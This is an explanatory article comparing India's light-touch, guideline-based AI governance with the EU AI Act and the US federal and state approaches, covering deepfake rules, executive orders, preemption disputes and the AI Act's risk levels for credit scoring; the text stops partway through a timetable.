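# India's light-touch AI regulation compared with the EU and US approaches

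## The three approaches and the claim that India stands between them

Governments regulate AI through laws, official guidance and voluntary commitments, trying to limit its harms while keeping its benefits. India, the European Union and the United States do this differently, and Indian officials and advisers describe India's approach as a middle path between the other two. Amlan Mohanty, an AI policy expert, summarized this view on 19 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, calling India's system a "light-touch, agile, flexible framework" in which the government would still step in against particular dangers, such as deepfakes.

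A light-touch regulator avoids new general duties, licences and approvals, and acts only against specific harms, such as deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to pass for real. In *India positions balanced AI regulation as model for global south* (2026), published by Lokmat Times, the news agency ANI contrasted India's "calibrated middle path" with both a largely free-market approach and sweeping legislation such as the AI Act, the EU's binding regulation on AI. Mohanty added that India's model could serve as an example for the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

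ANI did not say which country follows the free-market approach, but the Indian government plainly has the US in mind. In July 2026 another agency, IANS, reported that the government had consistently ruled out copying either the AI Act or the lighter approach "initially adopted by the United States" (*India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, Prokerala, 2026).

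Mohanty was partly describing his own work. In July 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for AI, appointed a committee to draft a national policy. Its report, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), lists Mohanty as one of eleven committee members. The journalist Murali Krishnan called him one of the lead authors in *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (2025). At the time of the summit he held fellowships at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and at the research institute Carnegie India. Two months later Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, hired him to lead its policy work in India, according to CIO Insider's *Anthropic Appoints Amlan Mohanty as India Policy Head* (2026).

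Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's AI Strategy*, predicted that a light-touch approach would appeal to the Global South. They also complained that India had no coherent strategy for regulating AI at the time and was fighting deepfakes with ad hoc advisories and legal threats.

### Statutes, rules, executive orders and guidelines

Much of the disagreement over whether India is strict or lenient comes from treating different kinds of documents as equally binding.

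A statute, such as India's Information Technology Act of 2000, is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone within its scope until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. The EU's AI Act has a similar rank. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it together, and it applies directly in all 27 countries.

Ministries and regulators write rules using powers that a statute gives them. These rules are binding, like the statute itself, but a ministry can change them without a new Act of parliament. India used this route for deepfakes in February 2026, when the government amended rules made under the Information Technology Act. *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that platforms such as X and Instagram must now remove AI-generated content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it.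 India therefore has binding legal duties on AI content without having passed an AI law.

An executive order is an instruction from the US President to federal agencies. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, President Trump directed agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An order places no duties on private companies unless a statute lets the President impose them, and a later President can revoke it. Trump revoked the previous administration's AI policy, as he recalled in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

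Baker Botts' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* explains that the December 2025 order directs federal agencies to identify "onerous" state AI laws, challenge them in court, restrict funding to states that keep them, and take steps towards preemption, which is the overriding of state law by federal law. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the order less exactly, as prohibiting states from passing further AI laws. An executive order cannot do that, and six months later another law firm, Pillsbury, noted that states were still passing AI laws.

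The Guidelines are advisory. Pawan Duggal, an Indian cybersecurity lawyer, told Murali Krishnan that nobody faces legal consequences for ignoring them. Rahul Matthan, who sat on the drafting committee with Mohanty, wrote in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (2025) that the document contains the committee's recommendations and that the government must decide which of them to carry out. Guidelines can still matter, since a regulator may later make one binding, and the committee expected this to happen to some of its voluntary measures as the industry matures.

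### The technology and its uses

Governments also differ in what they regulate. Suppose a lender in Bengaluru uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. A government that regulates how AI is used would apply its lending, consumer and discrimination laws to the decision, whatever software produced it. A government that regulates the technology would set requirements for the AI model itself, such as safety tests before release, whether or not anyone uses it for lending.

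According to the Guidelines, India's general approach is to let each sector's regulator govern applications of AI rather than regulate the underlying technology. The EU regulates both, as do the American states taken together. Colorado has a law on algorithmic discrimination, while California and New York have laws on the most powerful models.

Regulating uses appeals to a government with few AI specialists because existing regulators already understand their sectors. The central bank, for example, can already recognize a bad lending decision. This approach works less well when the danger lies in the model itself and could appear in any sector. If a model can help an intruder break into computer networks, no single sector's regulator is responsible for it.

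Four terms are necessary for following who owes what:

- A developer is the organisation that builds an AI system. The AI Act's word is "provider".
- A deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use. If the Bengaluru lender buys its loan software from another company, the lender is the deployer and the seller is the developer. If it builds its own, it is both.
- A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many different tasks, such as a large language model. The loan software may well run on one, which adds a further developer to the chain, often in another country.
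- A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

The most advanced AI models keep changing, so a law on frontier models needs a test for which models it covers. In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "frontier model" because it depends only on a model's cyber capabilities.

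### How each approach took shape

The EU moved first when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It is a single law covering all sectors. According to Squire Patton Boggs, it sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few practices (such as manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm), and requires documentation and compliance from those responsible for high-risk systems, with penalties for failure. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models.

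The current US approach dates from 23 January 2025, when Trump ordered his administration to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In December 2025 he described the goal as a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Congress has passed no general AI law. The federal government's main step on frontier models has been to ask companies, since June 2026, to give it up to 30 days to assess such models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Colorado, Utah, Illinois, California and Texas, however, all have AI statutes, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's.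 "Free market" is therefore a fair description of what the federal government wanted in 2025, but a poor one of the law that a company in California has to obey.

India's approach took shape on 5 November 2025, when MeitY published the Guidelines. In them, the committee advised relying on existing laws and voluntary measures and saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage". At the launch, IT Secretary S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said India had "consciously chosen not to lead with regulation" (quoted in Mandal, Neema and Jain, *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025). In July 2026, however, he said the time had probably come "to look at a separate legislation", and on 8 October his minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*,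 2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

In late 2025, the Indian and US federal positions looked closer than the phrase "middle path" suggests. An annex to the Guidelines describes the US approach as pro-innovation, with voluntary commitments and some executive orders, and India's as "balanced, agile, flexible, and pro-innovation", also with voluntary measures. Mohanty told Murali Krishnan in November 2025 that India favoured "self-regulation and voluntary measures", and his detailed contrast was with the EU. His February 2026 account of India's approach gave more room to government intervention, and by then the new deepfake rules were an example of it.

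The US position has also moved. S. Krishnan remarked in July 2026 that the loudest voice against AI regulation had come from the US, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". "Regulating" is a strong word for a voluntary scheme, but the remark shows why it is difficult to describe India's approach as a middle path. India's position relative to the US and EU can change when their policies change, even if its own policy stays the same.

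### Why the three governments want different things

India mostly uses AI built elsewhere. Mohanty and Sahu noted in 2024 that the general-purpose models available there were mostly of foreign origin, and Anthropic counts India as the second-largest market for its chatbot, Claude.ai. To change this, the government is funding Indian models, and in the first phase it supported four startups with help worth up to a quarter of their computing costs. But it expects the earliest gains to come from using AI in farming, clinics, schools and banks, in many languages. The Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), refers to a "deployment-first philosophy", and Vaishnaw stressed large-scale diffusion of AI at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to the government's Digital India site. On this view, every compliance cost for a hospital or small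 lender slows the adoption that the government wants most.

Dependence on imports does not fully explain India's choice. European businesses also rely heavily on American models, yet the EU concluded nearly the opposite, that a large market lets regulators set terms for foreign developers. India has a large enough population to try the same, but its government has so far valued speed more. It also has less regulatory capacity to spare, a constraint that the drafting committee acknowledged.

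The EU's first reason for regulating AI is its single market, in which a product that is lawful in one member state should be lawful in all. If each country wrote its own AI law, a developer could face 27 of them, so EU lawmakers wanted one common law. They also wanted the AI Act to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The Act therefore covers hiring and credit, where a bad automated decision can leave someone without a job or a home.

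The US hosts the leading AI developers, so strict rules on frontier models would fall first on its own companies. Trump argued at the start of Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that the country leads in AI partly because it refuses to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". The US also has a patchwork of state laws, similar to the patchwork of national laws the EU feared. The EU responded with a demanding common law, while the Trump administration has tried to remove state laws, with few federal duties to replace them. The order also addresses security, where hosting the developers is a reason for stricter rules, since the most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in American laboratories.

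### Four questions for comparing them

Four narrower questions test the middle-path claim better than words like "light" and "strict," which are too vague. The Bengaluru lender can illustrate each question.

1. **What is binding?** The lender can ignore a guideline on fair AI. It cannot ignore the Reserve Bank of India, which issues rules for banks and other lenders. A country with no AI law can still bind AI users tightly through older statutes, and a country with many AI policies may bind nobody.

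2. **Who must act?** A duty to test for bias could fall on the lender, on the company that sold it the software or on the developer of the underlying model. Each knows something that the others do not: the model's developer knows how it was trained, and the lender knows which applicants it turned away. The Press Information Bureau concedes that India has not made clear how liability divides between developers, deployers and users.

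3. **Who enforces?** India relies chiefly on its ministries and sector regulators. The EU divides the work between the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities. In the US, federal agencies use their existing powers and state attorneys general enforce state laws. A duty is worth little if the body in charge of it lacks the staff to check or the power to demand documents.

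4. **What happens after harm?** A rejected applicant wants to know why, to have someone look at the decision again and perhaps to receive compensation. A fine goes to the state and gives the applicant none of these. Nor do strict rules before release guarantee an easy remedy afterwards, so a government can score well on the first three questions and still leave the injured person with nowhere to go.

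## Choosing between a new law, existing laws and voluntary measures

A government that wants to prevent a harm from AI can pass a new law, enforce the laws it already has, or ask companies to take precautions voluntarily. India's drafting committee recommended all three in sequence, with new AI laws last. The EU started with a new law. In the US, state legislatures have passed AI laws while the President has tried to override them.

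### The seven sutras and the six pillars

The committee borrowed its principles from finance. In August 2025 a Reserve Bank of India committee published seven principles for AI in the financial sector and called them sutras, a Sanskrit word for short rules. The committee behind the *India AI Governance Guidelines* adapted them for every sector:

1. Trust is the Foundation. Without trust, people will not adopt AI and innovation will stall.
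2. People First. Humans should keep the final say over AI systems wherever possible.
3. Innovation over Restraint. Regulators should favour responsible innovation over caution, if all else is equal.
4. Fairness and Equity. Developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
5. Accountability. Developers and deployers should stay visible and answer for what their systems do.
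6. Understandable by Design. Users and regulators should get clear explanations of how a system works, as far as that is technically feasible.
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability. Systems should withstand shocks, detect anomalies early and use resources efficiently.

"Innovation over Restraint" contributes most to the Guidelines' light-touch reputation, but the committee made it conditional: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

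Taken literally, the sutra is a tie-breaker. Suppose the Reserve Bank could prevent unfair loan refusals either by approving every lender's software in advance or by checking a sample of decisions afterwards. If both methods protected applicants equally well, the sutra would favour the later checks because they let lenders adopt new software sooner. If the later checks left more applicants unfairly refused, other things would not be equal, and the sutra would not settle the choice.

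Real policy options are rarely equal in all other respects, and the committee gave no method for deciding when they are. A lot therefore depends on whether officials remember the condition. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* includes it in the body but omits it from the key takeaways on the first page, which present innovation over restraint as an unconditional priority.

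The other six sutras resemble EU principles. The AI Act, for example, requires human oversight, transparency and robustness from high-risk systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. India and the EU disagree more about whether companies should face penalties for failing to meet such standards than about the standards themselves.

The committee grouped its recommendations under six pillars. The first two, infrastructure and capacity building, are more about spending than regulation. The government is subsidising access to more than 38,000 AI chips, and the committee wants more training for officials, who it admitted often lack the technical knowledge to oversee AI. The next two pillars, "policy and regulation" and "risk mitigation", cover the choice between laws and voluntary measures. The last two, accountability and institutions, cover who is responsible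 for harm and which bodies enforce the rules.

### From existing laws to new ones

The committee advised against a separate AI law "at this stage", citing "the current assessment of risks". Its advice could change if the risks do. At the launch of the guidelines, IT Secretary S. Krishnan described the focus as "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

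The first step is to apply existing laws, and the committee's main example was the deepfake. If a fraudster uses AI to imitate a man's voice and persuades his daughter to send money, the crime is cheating by impersonation. Section 66D of the Information Technology Act already punishes this when it is done with a computer, and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, punishes it in general. Both provisions punish the deception, whatever software the fraudster uses.

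An annex matches other harms to statutes in the same way, and some of the matches are weak. For the use of personal data to train AI without consent, the committee pointed to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, but it noted elsewhere that the Act would come into force only once the government had issued rules to implement it. For hiring software that discriminates, the committee listed four statutes. One regulates wages, and the others protect disabled people, transgender people, and the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which are historically disadvantaged groups. Relying on existing laws leaves any gaps in them unfilled. For example, none of the four statutes clearly covers a Muslim applicant whom the software rejected because of his name, though the committee called its list illustrative.

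The second step is to look for these gaps in existing laws. The committee saw an "urgent need" for a comprehensive review and gave the example of the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, India's law against prenatal sex selection. India forbids doctors to tell parents the sex of a foetus because some families would abort girls. AI models can now analyse radiology images, and the committee warned that people could misuse them to determine the sex. It did not explain exactly where the law falls short, but one possible problem is that the Act works largely by registering and inspecting the clinics and machines that carry out scans, while a parent could use software to analyse the image at home.

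Third, Parliament would amend particular statutes to close the gaps. The committee gave most attention to the Information Technology Act of 2000. The Act's term for an online platform, "intermediary", also covers telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes. Intermediaries have a safe harbour, meaning legal immunity for what their users post, if they do not select or modify the material. A chatbot generates its own material, so the immunity probably does not extend to many AI systems, and the committee wanted the Act to make this clear. Such amendments are smaller than a general AI law but not necessarily quicker, since each still needs a vote in Parliament.

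While this work goes on, companies are supposed to adopt voluntary measures, which is the fourth step. These include published principles, technical standards, joint commitments and audits. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, has for example issued a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. Since nobody can enforce such a standard, the committee proposed incentives:

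- access to regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials in which a company gets some legal immunity and publishes what it tested and what went wrong
- certificates, ratings or endorsements from the government
- technical help and toolkits that make compliance easier
- venture capital for companies that take a responsible approach

The government controls the first three but has much less influence over private investors. The committee also hoped for pressure from competitors, civil society groups and parliamentary hearings. It suggested that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule for the next nine to twelve months.

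The fifth step is to turn some voluntary measures into mandatory minimum requirements, which sector regulators would enforce. In digital lending, the Reserve Bank's 2022 guidelines already require transparency and consent. The Bengaluru lender might also adopt a voluntary fairness standard and get certified. If the standard proved useful and inexpensive at several lenders, the Reserve Bank could make it compulsory for all lenders. The best argument for the whole sequence is that a rule companies have already tried is less likely to require something useless or impossible.

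However, the committee set no date or threshold for making a measure mandatory, and wrote only that this may happen "as the industry matures". New laws, the sixth step, are in the long-term part of its action plan and would respond to "emerging risks and capabilities". The committee did not specify how many years the long term covers, but within nine months Krishnan was talking about separate legislation.

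The Guidelines also advise regulators on choosing their own instruments. Regulators should pick the least burdensome option that achieves the goal, concentrate on "real and present harm" or threats to life and livelihood, and avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". India had recent experience with mandatory approvals.

### The advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, MeitY advised online platforms that offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users "must be done so with explicit permission of the Government of India", according to the agency report in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. The advisory came after Google's Gemini chatbot answered a journalist's question about the Prime Minister shortly before a national election. Platforms also had to warn users that AI output might be wrong and embed metadata in AI-generated content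 to make it traceable, as the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) explains.

Startups protested that the permission requirement could put them out of business and would favour large companies, which can afford compliance staff. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, identified more basic problems. The ministry had not made clear which platforms the advisory covered, what would happen to those that ignored it, or what counted as an under-tested model. The advisory also did not rest directly on any existing law, and the government's clarifications added to the confusion.

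On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* reports that the new version dropped the permission requirement and the status reports that platforms had to file. It kept the demand that platforms prevent users from creating unlawful content with AI.

MeitY reversed its decision in two weeks, faster than a parliament could have repealed a statute, and Nachiappan takes this as evidence of a nimble government. But a parliament would probably have had to define the statute's terms and name a penalty before passing it. MeitY could skip this work because an advisory needs no vote, and for those two weeks companies did not know whether they needed permission to operate.

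By then India was already working on a more considered approach. A subcommittee set up in November 2023 wrote a draft report, which the ministry released for comment on 6 January 2025, according to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The consultation closed on 27 February, according to the website of IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. Government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF, 2025), a digital rights group which responded, called self-regulation and broad ethical principles "helpful starts" that could not guarantee people's rights without enforceable legal standards.

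The government took the opposite approach. In July 2025 it appointed the new drafting committee. The LexisNexis news report *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes the committee's text as "a significantly changed revision" of the January draft.

### The EU's single regulation

The EU can legislate through a directive or a regulation. A directive sets a goal, and each member state writes its own law to reach it, while a regulation is itself the law in every member state. National laws written under the same directive can differ, which is partly why EU lawmakers replaced their 1995 data protection directive with a regulation, the GDPR. They also chose a regulation for AI, to keep one text for the whole single market.

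This reason for an AI law applies much less to India, where Parliament can already legislate on information technology for the whole country. The EU's other main reason, protecting people's rights, does apply, because companies may have little commercial motive to protect them. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it has a strong reason to check whether its software approves borrowers who are likely to default. It has much less reason to check whether the software wrongly rejects reliable borrowers, especially if they belong to a small group, and a voluntary code lets the lender decide whether to do so.

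The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law, and the technology changed in the meantime. The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no duties specific to general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the legislators were well into their work, and they had to add rules for such models. Correcting the Act is slow too. When the Commission decided in November 2025 that companies needed more time to prepare for the high-risk duties, it could only propose a delay, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments had to approve.

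### The American fight over state laws

In Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, Trump objected to the patchwork of state AI laws. He argued that having fifty regulatory regimes is hardest on startups and that some states' laws reach companies beyond their borders. He singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it may force AI models to produce false results.

Since preemption normally takes an act of Congress or a rule that an agency makes under one, Trump used less direct methods:

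- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make states on the list ineligible for part of the federal money for rural broadband.
- Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, had to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones.
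- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain when that law overrides state AI laws.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft could not override state laws on child safety, data centres or a state government's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the draft, so the task force can still sue over such laws.

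Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the list of state laws was due on 11 March 2026. In May, the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had still not published it. The broadband penalty and the Communications Commission's proceeding both depended on the list. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that about $20 billion of the broadband money was still on hold at the end of June, when the official in charge promised guidance "this summer".

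The litigation began with Colorado, where in April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit against the state's law brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered blocking it. No court had ruled on the dispute before the governor signed a replacement law on 14 May, which mainly requires companies to notify people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

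This is the closest the administration has come to a victory over a state AI law, though it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once before Trump signed his order.

Minnesota banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from clothed ones, with a penalty of $500,000 for each violation. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that xAI sued on free speech grounds on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and that the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company. According to the litigation tracker AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court declined to block the law in September, and xAI appealed. The judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, so the free speech question remains open.

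Minnesota's ban also differs from how India's Guidelines treat deepfakes. It punishes the company that supplies the tool, while the Indian statutes the committee listed punish a person who deceives or defames somebody.

The FTC proposed its policy statement on 1 July. It argues that a state law that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers could conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices, because the altered answers could deceive customers. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal specifically mentioned the Colorado law, which the state had replaced seven weeks earlier.

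Only Congress could quickly settle whether states may regulate AI, and it has refused so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans tried again that November. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a later bipartisan House draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could not pass or enforce laws on the development of AI models for three years.

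Congress had not passed a preemption statute by 29 November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast reviewed the dispute, and the proposals were becoming more favorable to the states. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable models, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so a law that simply cancels state protections looks unlikely for now.

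### Whether the US is a free market

The phrase "free market" describes the US federal government's treatment of ordinary commercial AI reasonably well. A lender in Ohio that buys AI software takes on no new federal AI duties but still has to obey older federal laws on credit and discrimination, so its position is quite similar to that of the lender in Bengaluru. A company in a state with its own AI law may have stricter obligations than either.

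The phrase does not fit the US federal government's handling of frontier models since mid-2026. The review of new models that Trump introduced in June is formally voluntary, and *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) stressed that it gives officials no power to approve or block a release. In July, however, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and organisations could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

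Despite such assurances, Adam Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026). He noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered because the government had not published the framework. Some in the technology industry, which had backed Trump for his hands-off policy, were even longing for the previous administration's style of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The administration still describes its approach as cooperation. When it announced another executive order and an accord with the industry on 29 September, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

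In both the American arrangement and India's advisory of March 2024, officials wanted a say over new models before their public release, but no statute clearly gave them one. India made its demand publicly and withdrew it after two weeks of protest. The American framework is harder for a company to challenge because the company was formally free to decline it and the public cannot read it.

### How the instruments compare

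Supporters of guidelines usually argue first that they are faster than legislation. India's record only partly supports this, since its non-binding guidelines were published two years after the subcommittee was formed. That is faster than the AI Act, but not by a wide margin. Existing laws are by far the fastest option because police can already use them to charge someone who commits fraud with a deepfake. Guidelines save time mainly when a government later wants to change them.

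A new statute can give developers more certainty. They can read the AI Act to find their duties and the penalties for neglecting them, even if some details remain vague until courts and standards bodies fill them in. An existing law can be much less certain when its drafters never imagined the technology. For example, nobody can be sure how the word "intermediary" applies to a chatbot in India until a court rules on it. Guidelines can reduce this uncertainty without imposing new duties. The committee recommended a master circular, a single official document listing the laws that apply to AI and explaining how to comply with them. For a small company without a legal department, this might be more useful than another set of principles.

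Guidelines are also easy to reverse, which is probably the strongest argument for them. A government that regulates a fast-changing technology will make mistakes, so it should prefer mistakes it can undo. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before its main duties had taken effect but after companies had spent two years preparing for them. A voluntary standard that turned out badly would have cost them less. But companies have little reason to invest in complying with guidelines that may soon disappear, and the same is true of executive orders.

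The argument also requires that the harm done while a government waits be small or visible enough to prompt a correction. Deepfakes meet the second condition because victims recognise them, complain and attract press coverage, which helps explain why India's first binding rules on AI content dealt with them. Discrimination by software is harder to detect. A woman whom a hiring system rejects does not see the applications of the men it accepted, and usually does not know that software made the decision. The committee wants India's risk framework to rest on "empirical evidence of harm" and proposed a national database of AI incidents to collect it, but companies would report incidents voluntarily. A government that waits for evidence before acting will therefore tend to address the harms that victims can detect for themselves.

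Voluntary measures have a related weakness, since they bind only the companies that adopt them. A careful company pays for testing that a careless competitor skips. Certificates can make up for that expense if customers look for them, but they will help little in lending or hiring, where the lender or employer chooses the software and the applicant bears the consequences.

The approaches also differ in democratic consent. Elected representatives voted for the AI Act and for the state laws that Trump opposes, whereas India's Guidelines came from an eleven-member committee of officials, academics, policy experts and people from the technology and legal professions. None of the members' listed affiliations is with a consumer or civil rights organisation. The public commented on the January draft, but the committee's account mentions no second round of comments on the heavily revised text. This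 would matter little if the Guidelines stayed advisory, but regulators could later use their existing powers to make parts of them compulsory. Those parts would then bind people without Parliament having debated them.

Consent is also the best argument for Trump's side of the preemption dispute. AI developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so a strict law in Colorado can shape products used in Texas, where nobody voted on it. This is a reason for Congress to pass a national law, but it does not show that a President may cancel the laws of fifty elected legislatures while Congress declines to act. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, has made the legal version of this point throughout the dispute, and so far no court has contradicted him.

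The Indian committee thought voluntary measures would not be enough for every use of AI. It wrote that low-risk uses might need only basic commitments, such as publishing reports and handling complaints, while high-risk uses in areas like health and finance might need additional safeguards. Officials have to decide which uses are high-risk before they can act on this advice, and the committee left that classification for India to develop later.

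## Sorting AI uses by risk and setting duties

In the AI Act, EU lawmakers listed the uses of AI they considered dangerous and set duties for each level of risk. India plans to base its risk classification on records of harm, and the US has no national classification.

Lending is a useful test of these approaches because India, the EU and the US all supervise banks already. Suppose banks in Mumbai, Munich and Denver buy the same AI model from a software company. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to predict how likely she is to repay a personal loan. Each bank turns down applicants who score below a threshold.

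### The four levels of the AI Act

The Act divides AI systems into four levels:

- Prohibited practices are illegal. They include harmful manipulation and "social scoring", which means rating people on their general behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated matters. Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as the Slovenian regulator explains in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent.
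- High-risk systems are legal but have to meet detailed requirements.
- Some systems carry transparency duties. The developer of a chatbot, for example, has to make sure people know that they are talking to a machine.
- Everything else is minimal risk. Most AI software, such as spam filters, belongs here, and the Act asks little of the companies that use it beyond supporting their staff's understanding of AI.

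A system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Purpose here means the use the developer states in its instructions and marketing, so a developer can usually work out the risk level before building anything.

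Annex III lists software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, which makes the Munich model high-risk. The same model would not be high-risk if its only purpose were to detect fraud or score companies. A developer can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts documents by type. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as a credit-scoring model does.

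The levels can overlap. If the Munich bank let applicants talk to a chatbot that also scored them, both the high-risk requirements and the transparency duties would apply.

### What the Munich bank and its supplier must do

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the developer, wherever it is. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that it covers developers outside the EU who sell their systems there. Once the high-risk rules apply, a software company in Bengaluru would have to take these steps before selling its model to the Munich bank:

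1. Identify the risks to people's health, safety and rights, reduce them, and repeat the exercise for as long as the model is in use.
2. Check that the training and testing data are relevant and representative, and look for biases in them.
3. Write technical documentation, and build the model so that it logs its own operation.
4. Design it so that a person can understand its scores, overrule them and switch it off.
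5. Test its accuracy, its robustness and its resistance to attack.
6. Complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the model meets all these requirements, and sign a declaration that it does.
7. Register the model in a public EU database.

For credit scoring, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outside body has to examine the model. Developers who follow the EU's official technical standards are also presumed to comply, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. So the EU's rules before launch consist largely of self-certification, as India's voluntary measures do, although a false declaration is against the law in the EU.

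Testing for bias can require personal data whose use is restricted by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. To find out whether the model treats Muslim applicants worse than others, testers must know which applicants are Muslim. The Act already made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 widened the legal basis for this kind of testing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

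As a deployer, the bank must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system in deciding on their loans. Before using the model, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, describing which groups the model could harm, how, and what the bank would do about it. It must then send the results to the supervisor. Most private companies that use high-risk systems do not have to do this assessment, but the Act requires it for credit scoring and some kinds of insurance pricing.

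None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly to give standards bodies time to finish their work. This is the timetable as of December 2026:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and the duty concerning staff's understanding of AI |
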